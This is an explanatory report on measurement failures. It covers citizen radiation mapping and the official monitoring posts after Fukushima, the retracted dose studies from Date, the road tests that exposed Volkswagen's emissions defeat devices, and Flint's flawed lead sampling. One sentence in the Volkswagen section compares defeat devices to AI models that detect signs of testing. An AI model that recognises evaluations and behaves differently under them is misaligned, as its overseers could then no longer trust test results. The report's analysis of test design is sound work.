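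Hultquist and Cervone (2018), in *Citizen monitoring during hazards*, made a broader comparison of Safecast's readings with the government's aerial survey. They converted Safecast's counts into the survey's units, then allowed for natural background radiation and for the decay of caesium, because a reading from 2013 should be lower than one from 2011 even if both instruments are perfect. They matched the volunteers' points with the aerial results for the same areas and repeated the comparison at several levels of detail. The two sources showed similar spatial patterns, and the correlations were statistically significant.

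With so many readings, even a fairly weak correlation would be statistically significant, so the similarity of the patterns is the more useful result. A correlation also does not show that two instruments agree on the level. If every volunteer reading had been exactly half the aircraft's, the correlation would still have been perfect. Coletti and colleagues concluded that the high correlation alone made Safecast useful for detecting and following fallout in an emergency. That is reasonable for finding out which areas are worse than others, but estimating the dose in a particular street also requires knowing whether the level is right.

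The aircraft's values were probably higher for two reasons. An aircraft measures the average over a wide area, which in Fukushima includes fields and forests, while volunteers drove mostly on roads. Rain washes caesium off asphalt more easily than out of soil, so roads tend to be less contaminated. A car's body also blocks some radiation. *Radiation doses around the Fukushima Dai-Ichi Nuclear Power Plant*, a thesis on the official surveys, gives a modelled correction factor of 1.31 for car readings, which implies that uncorrected readings were about a quarter too low. The correction may be smaller for a bGeigie on the outside of a car.

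By contrast, Cervone and Hultquist (2018), in *Calibration of Safecast dose rate measurements*, found that Safecast's fixed divisor gave higher values than the official measurements. They attributed this to the two forms of caesium on the ground, whose proportions changed quickly at first. Caesium-134 loses half its radioactivity in about two years, while caesium-137 takes about 30. By 2020 only about a twentieth of the original caesium-134 remained. Cervone and Hultquist proposed a divisor that changes over time and reported that it reduced the difference from US government data.

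Safecast published a rebuttal arguing that the paper was flawed and rested on crucial misunderstandings. The disagreement is about the level of the readings and doesn't affect their geographical pattern. The volunteers' maps are therefore strong evidence of which places were more contaminated than others, and somewhat weaker evidence of the exact dose rate at any one place. Safecast kept the original counts, so readers who prefer the changing divisor can apply it themselves.

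### The dispute over the monitoring posts

The government had been short of instruments, but by 2012 the science ministry had installed almost 700 monitoring posts in Fukushima and neighbouring prefectures. These fixed instruments displayed the dose rate at one spot and transmitted it to a public website. By February 2013 there were 2,700 posts. Many stood in schoolyards and parks, where residents could take readings beside them with their own counters.

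Journalists and academics soon noticed that the posts often showed lower levels than the ground around them. In October 2012 a Japanese group, the Association for Citizens and Scientists Concerned about Internal Radiation Exposures, reported a difference of 10 to 30 per cent close to the posts. It suggested that parts of the posts were shielding the detectors and accused the government of deliberately skewing the readings. The group published graphs and calculations but not its original data, so others could not check how it reached its figures.

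Greenpeace had noticed the problem that March in a park in a suburb of Fukushima City. A new monitoring post stood in the middle of a small patch where workers had replaced the soil, and radiation levels rose sharply as soon as the team stepped off it. Between 16 and 19 October, Greenpeace teams checked 40 posts across the city. Greenpeace (2012) reported that at 75 per cent of them, readings close to the post were lower than in the immediate surroundings, and that contamination within 25 metres was up to six times higher than at the post.

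If the government had placed the posts at random, about half would have stood in spots with less radiation than their surroundings, or perhaps slightly more than half, because a few hot spots can raise an area's average. Thirty out of 40 is well above that, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would produce 30 or more heads only about once in a thousand tries. The coin comparison is imperfect, though, because Greenpeace measured at several distances from each post, often in only one or two directions, and a team that checks more places is more likely to find one with a higher reading. The "six times" figure has the same weakness because it is the largest contrast found near any of the posts.

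Safecast's *Information, Misinformation, Disinformation* is the most careful account of the dispute. Using Greenpeace's spreadsheet, the group found that the government's monitoring posts generally gave higher readings than Greenpeace's own instrument held beside them at a height of one metre. One would expect the opposite if the government had adjusted the posts to read low.

Safecast's own checks also suggested that the instruments were accurate. At a post near Fukushima railway station, the display showed 0.286 µSv/h and a bGeigie beside it showed 0.29. But workers had recently laid new asphalt in front of the post, and the bGeigie counted 87 CPM on its surface, compared with 1,000 CPM on the old asphalt a few metres away.

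These last two numbers are measurements of contamination on the ground, including beta particles, and a passer-by's dose rate differed much less. Safecast measured between 0.3 and 0.5 µSv/h around the station, up to 1.8 times the level at the post. It found similar differences elsewhere.

| Place | Monitoring post (µSv/h) | Safecast's readings nearby (µSv/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Park near Fukushima station | 0.28 | 0.3 to 0.5 around the station |
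| Fukushima University | 0.23, on grass | about 0.4 in the car park |
| Kawauchi elementary school | 0.093, in the schoolyard | 0.12 to 0.17 on the road beside it |

At one monitoring post displaying the equivalent of 0.053 µSv/h, one of Safecast's Geiger counters showed 0.155, almost three times as much. The group's scintillator, a more selective detector that uses a crystal like those on the US aircraft, showed 0.05, so the Geiger counter was probably wrong. Safecast warned that different types of instrument often disagreed below 0.1 µSv/h, but a resident who owned only a Geiger counter could easily have concluded that the government was hiding two thirds of the radiation.

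The government found one fault in the posts. In November 2012 it accepted that their batteries might be shielding the detectors and lowering the readings by about 10 per cent, and it agreed to move the batteries. Safecast gave the cost as ¥100.5 million in its English text and about ¥150 million in its Japanese one. The Japanese association had been right about the shielding, although the error the government admitted was at the bottom of the association's range.

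Safecast's close match at the station is consistent with this. A one-minute count at that level is uncertain by about 10 per cent, so a single comparison with a bGeigie could not reliably detect an error of that size. But the match rules out the much larger errors that some critics suspected.

Moving the batteries did not change where the posts stood. The authorities told Greenpeace that they did not intend to mislead anyone and that they published which areas around the posts they had decontaminated. Safecast heard two other explanations, that the posts were meant to show how low radiation would be once decontamination was complete, and that a low starting level would make any new release from the plant easier to notice.

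The second explanation makes technical sense. For example, a new release that added 0.05 µSv/h would raise the reading by half at a post on clean ground showing 0.1 µSv/h, but by only a tenth at a post already showing 0.5. But a post that is good at detecting new releases can still be a poor guide to radiation levels in the neighbourhood, and people who saw a reading displayed in their local park naturally took it to be the level throughout the park.

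So many posts stood on clean ground partly because local authorities had decontaminated schools and playgrounds first, to protect children, and these were also obvious places for a post. It is harder to explain why someone would lay new asphalt only in front of a post near a station. Safecast could not establish that anyone had set out to deceive residents, and suspected that nobody in charge had thought much about what they would want to know. The evidence supports that judgement. The readings were still misleading, because most displays did not show how small an area the number described.

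The ministry's website made the problem worse. A visitor had to choose a prefecture, a region and a municipality, and then look through a list of posts, which had 393 entries for the city of Koriyama. The site had no overview of the whole prefecture and gave only a short history for each post. In Kawauchi, it showed two posts about 100 metres apart when they stood less than two metres apart. Officials in Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, were already using a better method. They took readings at many points in each park and put up a map of the results at the entrance.

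Safecast's data mostly agreed with the official readings, as Franken himself told AFP in *'Citizen scientists' track radiation seven years after Fukushima* (2018). He thought the volunteers had an advantage because they measured their own homes, schools and workplaces. Official monitoring covered too few places in 2011, and in 2012 the problems were where the posts were sited and how the data were presented. Residents learned more by measuring ten metres from a monitoring post than beside it, where a second instrument could not reveal these problems.

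Some local governments came to see the volunteers as helpful. Under a programme that began in 2012, Safecast worked with the cities of Minamisoma, Koriyama and Tamura to measure radiation road by road. Japan Post also carried the group's instruments in Fukushima. Safecast had at first said it would not work directly with any government. This change made the resulting surveys less independent in one respect, but it also got instruments onto streets that volunteers might never have chosen.

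### The radiation doses of Date's residents

The posts and car surveys measure radiation in places, but a person's dose also depends on how long they spend in each place and how much radiation the walls of their home block. The government estimated personal doses with a formula that assumed everyone spends eight hours a day outdoors and 16 in a wooden house, where the dose rate is 40 per cent of the level outside. The average over the day is (8 + 16 × 0.4) ÷ 24, or 0.6 of the outdoor dose rate. Where the accident had added 0.19 µSv/h, the formula gives an extra dose of about 1 millisievert a year, which was the government's long-term target.

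Data from Date, a city about 50 kilometres north-west of the plant, made it possible to test this formula. In August 2011 the city began giving residents personal dosimeters, first to children and pregnant women and later to people of all ages. Makoto Miyazaki, a radiation health specialist at Fukushima Medical University, and Ryugo Hayano, a physicist at the University of Tokyo, compared the results with official aerial surveys. In a December 2016 paper, they estimated the true ratio at about 0.15 instead of 0.6. At that ratio, the same 0.19 µSv/h outdoors would add 0.25 millisieverts a year, a quarter of the official estimate. In a second paper in 2017, they used the lower ratio to estimate lifetime doses.

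Receiving only a quarter of the expected dose would have been welcome news for residents, but it also meant the city could justify spending much less on decontamination. The mayor had asked for the research and later used its results to suggest that a large part of Date did not need decontaminating, according to Tanimoto, Hamaoka and colleagues (2022), in *The mishandling of scientifically flawed articles about radiation exposure*.

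Residents discovered that the researchers had used some people's data without their consent. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that the city had supplied records for about 59,000 people, 27,000 of whom had not agreed. Retraction Watch's *Journal flags papers about radiation exposure following Fukushima disaster* (2019) quotes Hayano as saying that the 2017 paper gave average doses that were only a third of the true ones.

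The *Journal of Radiological Protection* retracted both papers in July 2020. The retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Fallout over Fukushima fallout papers continues as two are retracted* (2020), gives the missing consent as the reason. The publisher believed that the authors had not known of the problem, since someone else had supplied the data. Tanimoto and colleagues dispute this. They obtained the records through a freedom of information request and found a column showing whether each person had consented.

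The journal's retraction notice did not settle the scientific questions. Critics had sent the journal four letters about errors in the papers, including graphs that contradicted each other, confusion between the mean and the median, and lifetime doses that were too low. The journal accepted one letter and provisionally accepted the other three, then declined to publish any of them because it could not be sure they contained none of the unethically obtained data. Tanimoto's group includes people who wrote those letters, so it has an interest in the matter, but its complaint is serious because someone who read only the notice would think the calculations were sound apart from one wrong figure in a table.

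The mean and the median can differ a lot in data of this kind. If most people in a city work indoors and a few spend their days in contaminated woodland, the median reflects the indoor workers' doses and barely changes however high the others' doses are. An official deciding whether a district still needs cleaning has to know about both groups.

Separate evidence supports the general direction of the papers' findings, though not their exact result. In *Relationship between Individual External Doses, Ambient Dose Rates and Individuals’ Activity-Patterns*, researchers gave electronic dosimeters to 142 people in the affected areas and tracked their movements by GPS. The participants' extra doses averaged about a fifth of the extra dose rate outdoors, and about a third of what the government's formula predicted. Outdoor doses varied widely. The formula therefore overestimated a typical resident's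 dose, which is reasonable if the purpose is to protect people who spend more time outside than most.

The Date research was hardly an outside measurement. The city issued the dosimeters and supplied most of the data, the mayor requested the papers, and Miyazaki was an adviser to the city, which the second paper did not declare. The researchers also sent preliminary results to the head of the national nuclear regulator before a university ethics committee had approved the study. These facts don't prove that the ratio was wrong, but they do mean that the people whose doses were measured had no say in how their measurements were used, and that officials who stood to save money saw the results early.

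### Who still measures in 2026

Fifteen years after the accident, Safecast still maintains what Bonner calls the largest data set of environmental radiation ever assembled. Volunteers collect nearly all of it at their own expense. The group asks for donations and has also received institutional funding. The Knight Foundation gave it an early grant, the telecoms company Softbank sponsored a network of more than 300 fixed monitors that ran for over four years, and the Shuttleworth Foundation paid for a large part of the network that followed. A volunteer can buy and assemble a mobile counter alone, but a fixed monitor costs more and needs a host and a permanent connection.

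Bonner, a founder of Safecast, also credits the group with forcing changes in Japanese policy on evacuation and public information, but he gives no examples. Safecast's influence on public information is easier to trace, since the prefecture used its data and three cities invited it to survey their streets.

In Odaka, a textile town that the government evacuated in 2011, a smaller group of residents takes its own radiation readings. Tomoko Kobayashi, an innkeeper there, began measuring in 2012, while the town was still closed, and did her own surveys before she reopened her inn in 2016. Only about a third of the town's 13,000 people have returned. Twice a year, Kobayashi and other residents spend two weeks measuring radiation in the air at hundreds of places and turn the results into coloured maps that hang on the inn's walls, according to Associated Press' *Fukushima residents still track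 radiation 15 years after disaster* (2026).

The group also runs a laboratory that tests local food. Yukio Shirahige, who runs the testing, worked at the plant at the time of the accident and spent six months on the emergency clean-up. University researchers have given him equipment and support. He recently found more than 100 times the legal limit of radioactive material in some wild boar meat.

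That result is consistent with the official position on food. Fukushima Prefecture tests thousands of samples a year before products go on sale and says that everything in the shops is safe. It still restricts the sale of some mushrooms, river fish and other foods from the former evacuation zones. But people in the countryside also eat what they hunt, pick and grow, and they cannot learn from tests of shop goods whether a particular boar is safe.

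Shirahige acknowledges that radiation levels have fallen a great deal since 2011, but he is not yet willing to use the word "safe". Kobayashi says the residents have to keep measuring because the government talks as if the radiation had gone. Shirahige told Associated Press that as officials promote the region's recovery, "we are under growing pressure to be silent." He did not say who was applying the pressure, and neither he nor Kobayashi described any official attempt to stop their work.

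## Road tests of Volkswagen diesels, 2013 to 2015

US laboratory tests correctly measured the pollution from Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the cars contained software that recognised the test and reduced their pollution while it lasted. Engineers from West Virginia University exposed the difference between laboratory and road emissions by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The laboratory readings were correct but unrepresentative, like those from many of Fukushima's monitoring posts, which stood on ground that was cleaner than its surroundings.

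### The test on rollers

A manufacturer needs a certificate for each car model it sells in the US, showing that the model meets limits on several pollutants, including nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog. The NOx limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams per mile, or 0.043 grams per kilometre (g/km).

In the certification test, the car stays in place in a laboratory while its wheels turn a set of rollers. A driver follows a speed prescribed for each second of the test, and instruments measure the exhaust. The main driving cycle, the FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. Because the cycle never changes, two laboratories that test the same car should get nearly the same result, but the manufacturer also knows in advance exactly how the car will be driven.

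Volkswagen's software used several signals to infer that the car was being tested. The EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, the steering wheel hardly moves, even when the test simulates city driving. The speed follows a published pattern, and the air pressure stays almost constant because the car never climbs a hill. A real journey might match one of these patterns for a while, but it would rarely match all of them.

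When the signals matched, the car ran its emission controls fully. In normal driving it ran them less effectively, and its NOx emissions could reach 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen later disclosed that three successive generations of its diesel cars had a second set of engine settings intended only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

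The NOx controls were expensive or inconvenient to run. Some of the cars had a lean NOx trap, which stores NOx and regularly has to burn extra fuel to clear it. Others broke the NOx down by injecting a urea solution into the exhaust from a tank that needed repeated refilling. Volkswagen's engineers started designing the engine in about 2006 and soon realised that it could not meet the stricter new US limits and also satisfy customers.

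Regulators had known for decades that manufacturers might cheat in this way. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) reports that the EPA sued Volkswagen over "defeat devices", the legal term for equipment that disables emission controls, on four of its 1973 models, and that the company settled for $120,000. But official checks on cars were still done on rollers, even for cars that had already been driven 50,000 miles. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) notes that US rules required road measurements for heavy vehicles but not for cars.

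### A study that set out to find clean diesels

European researchers had already found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times the NOx allowed by European limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesels could do better, so it looked for examples among diesels sold in the US, where limits were stricter. Because the ICCT sponsored the tests hoping to find clean cars, the high readings are unlikely to reflect bias on its part.

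The West Virginia team proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000. It planned to work near its own campus and in northern Florida, but moved the tests to southern California because it could find suitable cars there. The move brought the team close to a certification laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. In slides about the project, West Virginia University (2019) acknowledged that "serendipity played a major role".

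The team tested three cars between March and May 2013. The Volkswagen Jetta, with a lean NOx trap, and the Volkswagen Passat, with urea injection, had the same 2.0-litre engine. The third car was a larger BMW, also with urea injection. The team rented the Jetta and the BMW and got the Passat from a private owner. None of the cars' computers showed a fault. The published report called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, although its reference list included an article about Volkswagen's 2.0-litre diesel engine.

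The team put a portable emissions measurement system, a Horiba OBS-2200, inside each car. A probe in the exhaust pipe measured the concentration of NOx, and a meter measured the flow of gas. The team multiplied the two to get the NOx emitted each second, added this up over the journey, and divided by the distance. For example, a car that emits 20 grams over 25 kilometres averages 0.8 g/km, about 19 times the limit.

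A separate generator powered the instruments so they would not draw electricity from the car. In the Volkswagens, the equipment and crew weighed a little over 300 kilograms, about as much as four passengers. The team checked the analysers against gases of known concentration before and after each route.

It also took the Passat to CARB's laboratory and measured the same exhaust with both the portable system and the laboratory's own instruments. On the certification cycle, the portable system measured 0.015 g/km of NOx and the laboratory's instruments measured 0.018. The portable system therefore read slightly low in that test, and an error of this size could not produce a result many times the limit.

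### What came out of the exhaust pipes

The team chose five routes, covering a Los Angeles highway, city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road that climbs about 1,000 metres. The table lists average NOx emissions on each route, with the multiple of the limit in brackets.

| Test | Jetta (g/km) | Passat (g/km) | BMW (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification cycle on rollers | 0.022 (0.5) | 0.016 (0.4) | not tested |
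| Los Angeles highway | 0.614 (14) | 0.344 (8) | 0.048 (1.1) |
| Los Angeles city streets | 0.989 (23) | 0.809 (19) | 0.070 (1.6) |
| Mountain road | 1.505 (35) | 0.671 (16) | 0.409 (10) |
| San Diego city streets | 1.480 (34) | 0.675 (16) | not tested |
| San Francisco city streets | not tested | 0.815 (19) | 0.053 (1.2) |

Thompson and colleagues reported that the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had easily passed the laboratory test on rollers.

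The Los Angeles city route is the most informative comparison because it closely follows the streets on which engineers originally based the certification cycle. The Jetta emitted 45 times as much NOx there as on the rollers, and the Passat about 50 times as much. Some difference was to be expected, because traffic was slower than in the certification cycle and the cars carried more weight than the rollers simulated. But the road tests began with a warm engine, which should have reduced emissions. The certification cycle begins with a cold engine, before the controls are working properly, and the Passat's NOx fell by 92 per cent once it had warmed up.

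The BMW's results helped to rule out a faulty portable system or a general failure of urea injection in real traffic, since either problem should have produced very high readings for the BMW too. Its emissions stayed fairly close to the limit on every route except the mountain road. The report describes these results as at or below the limit, although the averages in its own table are slightly above it. The BMW also showed that a manufacturer could sell a diesel with much lower emissions on the road, as the ICCT had hoped to demonstrate.

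The comparison between the cars was not perfect. The BMW drove the Los Angeles city route on a public holiday, when traffic was light, and averaged 38 km/h, compared with 24 km/h for the Volkswagens. It also differed from them in size and engine. These differences could explain part of the gap between the BMW and the Passat, but they could hardly explain a more than tenfold gap on the streets of two cities.

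### From the report to the admission

The team presented its data at a workshop in March 2014 and delivered the final report to the ICCT in May. The report suggested that the Passat might have done worse than the BMW because of a different control strategy, a different type of catalyst, a catalyst that was too small, or an attempt to use less urea. It did not accuse anyone of cheating, and it treated the Volkswagens' success on the rollers as further confirmation that the cars were working as intended.

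Volkswagen learned of the results that March, according to Automotive Fleet. For about a year, the company told regulators that various technical problems and unexpected driving conditions had caused the high emissions. In December 2014 it announced a voluntary recall. The following June, Volkswagen (2015) included a sample letter to owners in its instructions to technicians. The letter described the work as an "Emissions Service Action" on the engine's software.

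CARB tested cars again, in the laboratory and on the road, to check whether the recall had worked. It found only a limited improvement and widened its tests. None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the results. CARB and the EPA then made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the emissions properly. This threatened Volkswagen's US sales because federal law prohibits the sale of cars without a valid certificate, as EPA's *Laws and Regulations related to Volkswagen Violations* explains.

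On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September, and the company's chief executive resigned within a week. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) reports that nearly half a million US cars had the software. CARB gave Volkswagen 45 business days to propose a recall and later rejected its plan (CARB, *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*).

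The university could not have forced this admission. It had measured only three cars, and it warned in its report against drawing conclusions about others. It could show that emissions were high, but it could not demand the engine's software or make Volkswagen answer questions. The company could keep offering new technical explanations, and testing each one would take more cars and more money. CARB could do those tests in its own laboratory, and together with the EPA it could stop the next year's cars from going on sale.

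Even regulators with these powers had difficulty getting the truth. Volkswagen later agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and to obstructing justice by destroying documents, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty*. But the regulators had certified these cars since the 2009 model year, and the university's measurements gave them a reason to look more closely. According to the West Virginia slides, the university "investigated" and CARB "carried the torch".

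### Why more careful laboratory tests would have failed

CARB's laboratory ran the certification cycle twice on the Jetta and three times on the Passat. Both cars' average emissions were about half the limit or less, with little variation between runs. Repeating the test a hundred more times with better instruments would have measured the cars' emissions during the test more precisely, but it would also have made people more confident in a false conclusion about how much the cars polluted on the road.

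Southern Water's staff had to predict when someone would take a sample, whereas Volkswagen's software could recognise the test as it happened. So surprise inspections would not have helped if inspectors had used the usual test cycle. Any test that its subject can recognise has this weakness, including tests of AI models that detect signs of testing. The solution is to measure in ordinary use, or to vary the test so that the subject cannot tell the difference.

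Regulators adopted this approach after the admission. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks to find defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*, and CARB announced enhanced tests for diesel cars. CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* reports that by November 2015, further tests had produced evidence of defeat devices in larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models with 3.0-litre engines.

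### How small a difference a road test can detect

Road tests are less repeatable than laboratory tests because traffic, weather, hills and drivers vary. The Jetta emitted 0.41 g/km of NOx on one highway run and 0.81 g/km on the other. The higher run included rush-hour traffic and a period when the car was burning soot out of its particle filter, which tends to raise NOx. Even the lower result was more than nine times the limit, so the variation did not affect the conclusion.

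Having only two runs matters much more for a car near the limit. The BMW's average and spread on the Los Angeles city route imply that it emitted about 0.04 g/km on one run and about 0.10 on the other. The first would just meet the limit and the second is more than double it, so these runs cannot show whether the BMW normally complied there.

A high reading also does not prove cheating. The BMW averaged about ten times the limit on the mountain road, but that road was much steeper than anything in the certification cycle, and the study found no evidence that the car recognised tests. Many diesels with valid certificates exceed the limits in normal use. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition, describing a later study, put the average for diesel cars and other light diesel vehicles at 2.3 times the NOx limit. Volkswagen's results were suspicious because they were much higher, even on streets that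 resembled the official cycle.

Testing a car on only one kind of road can also miss high emissions. The team drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, though cold and rain limited emissions measurements to about 60 per cent of the distance. The car's emissions averaged six times the limit, but they were below it on flat stretches of highway in California's San Joaquin Valley, with the cruise control set to about 120 km/h.

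ICCT (2014) combined the West Virginia results with European data, for a total of 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. More trips make smaller differences easier to detect. If the variation between trips is random, four times as many trips halve the uncertainty in the average. Extra trips do not correct for a poor choice of roads, so a road test also needs routes that reflect how people normally drive.

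## How Flint passed its official lead tests, 2014 to 2015

Flint reported 90th-percentile lead levels of 6 parts per billion (ppb) for the second half of 2014 and 11 ppb for the first half of 2015, both below the action level of 15 ppb. But the city had sampled mostly low-risk homes and collected the water in ways that reduced the lead in the samples. In the second round, it also dropped two high results on the state's instructions.

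### The switch to the Flint River

For more than 45 years, Flint bought treated water from Detroit. In 2014, during a financial crisis, an emergency manager appointed by Michigan's governor was running the city in place of its elected leaders. The manager decided to use the Flint River until a new pipeline from Lake Huron was ready, and the city switched to river water on 25 April 2014.

Detroit had treated its water with orthophosphate, a chemical that helps the protective crust form inside lead pipes. Flint added nothing to replace it, and the crust began to break down, as it had in Washington.

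The city's treatment plant also started using a chloride-based chemical to remove organic matter. According to Pieper and colleagues, this raised the ratio of chloride to sulphate in the water from 0.45 to 2.04. Above about 0.5, corrosion can speed up where lead touches copper, because the two metals act like a weak battery and the lead dissolves. The river water also corroded iron. *A Case Study of Environmental Injustice* (Campbell, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) recounts that General Motors switched its local plant to another supply after finding rust on newly machined parts.

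The Lead and Copper Rule requires every water system serving more than 50,000 people to maintain corrosion control. The state regulator, the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ), thought it could wait for two six-month rounds of lead tests before deciding whether Flint needed treatment. Patrick Cook, an MDEQ engineer, told the EPA this in an email on 1 May 2015. If Flint did need treatment, the city could have up to two years to study the problem and two more to install the equipment. Cook's email is in Roy and Edwards (2015), *Chronology of MDEQ E-mails*, a selection of state correspondence published by the Virginia Tech team.

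On this reading of the rule, residents would drink river water without corrosion control while the city found out whether it was harming them, so their protection depended on accurate lead tests. The governor later appointed a five-member task force with experience in health, water and public policy to investigate. In its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016), the task force found no justification for the state's failure to require corrosion control when Flint switched to the river.

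### Which homes the city sampled

Half of a city's samples must come from homes with lead service lines, and the rest should come from homes with other lead plumbing, such as copper pipes joined with lead solder. The city has to choose these homes in advance and return to them in each round. It may replace a home only if it can no longer get in or the home no longer qualifies, and the replacement must be nearby and carry the same risk. Without these rules, a city could lower its lead figure by not going back to the homes with the highest lead levels.

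Flint told the state that every home it had sampled had a lead service line. Pieper and colleagues checked the addresses against a later database of the city's pipe records and found lead service lines at only seven of the 69 homes in the 2015 figure, or 10 per cent. For 2014, they report lead lines at 13 per cent of the 96 homes they could locate, but also give a count of nine homes, which would be 9 per cent. The database is right about a pipe's material only about 82 per cent of the time, but that error rate is too low for the true share to have been even half, let alone the 100 per cent Flint reported.

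The choice of homes could explain the official result almost by itself. Pieper and colleagues took random groups of 64 homes with copper service lines from the residents' August 2015 survey. The groups' 90th-percentile lead levels averaged 10.7 ppb, close to the city's 11 ppb and about a third of the average for groups in which half the homes had lead service lines. The comparison with the city's figure is only rough because the residents and the city collected samples differently.

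Flint could not reliably choose the right homes to test because it did not know where its lead pipes were. The plaintiffs' brief in *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri* (2016), a lawsuit over Flint's water, cites records showing that only six of the 324 sites the city had used since 1992 had confirmed lead service lines. It also describes a city administrator asking employees for samples from their own homes and suggesting an appeal on Twitter. The brief was written to support the plaintiffs' case, but the task force also found that the city had failed to identify homes with lead service lines or take enough samples from high-risk homes.

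Michigan's auditor general found that the state regulator had relied on the city's claims about the pipes when it could have verified them, Michigan Public (2015) reported.

In 2015 the city also retested only 13 of the 100 homes it had sampled in 2014, according to the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group that investigated the tests. The brief gives the number as 14. All the retested homes had been below 15 ppb in 2014. The city did not retest the home with the highest 2014 result, 37 ppb. Its owner, Andrew Armstrong, said he first heard about the result from Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech.

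The EPA later cited the two rounds as evidence that lead levels were rising rapidly. They probably were, but the increase from 6 to 11 ppb is poor evidence of how fast, because most of the homes in the second round were not in the first.

On 25 June 2015, five days before the second round closed, Adam Rosenthal of the state regulator emailed Michael Glasgow, the city's utilities administrator. Rosenthal said the 39 results so far put Flint over the action level, and he hoped the city had 61 more samples that would be below it. Flint ended up with 71 samples. The regulator then decided that 60 were enough because the city had fewer than 100,000 people, which is a threshold in the rule.

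According to the ACLU of Michigan, the last 30 homes in the official figure were all below the action level. Seven of them, none above 6 ppb, were close together on Flushing Road, where the city had replaced a water main in 2007. Utilities often replace lead service lines during such work. One resident said a neighbour who worked for the city's water department had asked for the sample. Someone may have deliberately chosen a street with little lead, or an employee short of time may have gone to neighbours because they were easy to reach.

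### Flushed taps and narrow bottles

Lead can be dissolved in the water or carried in particles. Dissolved lead builds up steadily while water stands in a pipe. Particles break off the pipe wall at irregular times and can lie in the plumbing until the flow picks them up. A single particle containing 20 micrograms of lead adds 20 ppb to a one-litre sample, enough to put a home over the action level.

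The city told residents to run the tap for several minutes the night before taking a first-draw sample. This washed out loose lead particles that might have been collecting for days. Dissolved lead could build up again overnight, but new particles had little time to collect. The sample could therefore contain much less lead than residents would drink on a morning when nobody had flushed the tap the night before.

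Virginia Tech retested 20 homes that the city had already tested, this time without flushing. Edwards told the ACLU of Michigan that the city's method had generally produced lower lead results and that the difference was statistically significant. The two sets of tests were done on different days, so some of the difference may have come from changes in the water. A comparison of 20 homes also doesn't show how far flushing lowered the lead figure for the whole city.

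The narrow-necked bottles also kept particles out of the samples, because residents had to run a thinner stream than they would to fill a kettle or saucepan. The task force found that Flint had not followed prescribed practices for flushing or bottle size.

The regulator responded to criticism of flushing by saying, correctly, that the rule did not prohibit it. Washington's utility had also told households to flush. But a city judges thousands of homes from only a few dozen samples, so it needs to test under conditions in which lead is likely to show up. Michigan has since made its method stricter. Flint's 90th-percentile lead level for the first half of 2026 was 3 ppb, based on the higher of the first and fifth litres at each of 61 checked sites, according to the State of Michigan's *Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon Mark Milestone, Completed Lead Service Line Replacement in Flint* (2026).

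### How 71 samples became 69

Even with the wrong homes and flushed taps, the 90th percentile of Flint's 71 samples was above the action level of 15 ppb. Nine tenths of 71 is 63.9, so the 90th percentile was roughly the 64th-lowest result. At least eight homes, those ranked 64th to 71st, must therefore have been above that level.

The regulator then told the city to drop two high results because they broke the testing guidelines. For the remaining 69 samples, the calculation gives 62.1, so the official figure became roughly the 62nd-lowest result. This was 11 ppb, two places down the original list. If the city had dropped only one result, the figure would have been 15.5 ppb by Michigan Public's calculation, still above the action level.

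One of the two dropped samples had the highest result in the round, 104 ppb, and came from the home of LeeAnne Walters. According to a handwritten note that the ACLU of Michigan obtained, it was dropped because the home had a whole-house water filter. Walters said that the city had told her to disable the filter before the test and that she had done so. If so, the filter was no reason to drop the sample. A working filter would more likely have lowered the lead reading than raised it.

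Jennifer Crooks of the EPA told the state in February 2015 that Walters's results had to be included in the 90th percentile calculation, but Michigan's auditor general later found that the state had been right to exclude both samples. The auditor's finding deserves serious consideration because a rule that limits testing to certain homes must let officials exclude samples from other homes.

But the regulator applied the rule strictly only to these two samples. It accepted the other 69, although only about a tenth of the homes had lead service lines and the city could not show which ones. If it had been as strict with the rest, it would have had to reject the whole round, because the sampling pool did not meet the requirements.

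The State of Michigan later became more open about exclusions. For the first half of 2018, it published its reasons and the wording of the rule in the *90th Percentile Lead and Copper Calculation Supporting Document*. For example, the document lists 407 sampling kits that the state excluded because each had two small bottles instead of a single one-litre bottle. Readers can check whether the state treated high and low results alike, which residents could not do in 2015.

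### Walters's tap and the Del Toral memo

Walters's family had moved into their house in 2011. It had no plumbing when they bought it, so they installed plastic pipes. They fitted a filter to remove iron and changed its cartridge every six months. After the city switched to the river, they eventually had to change it every six to 14 days, according to the timeline attached to *Interim Report on High Lead Levels in Flint Michigan* (2015).

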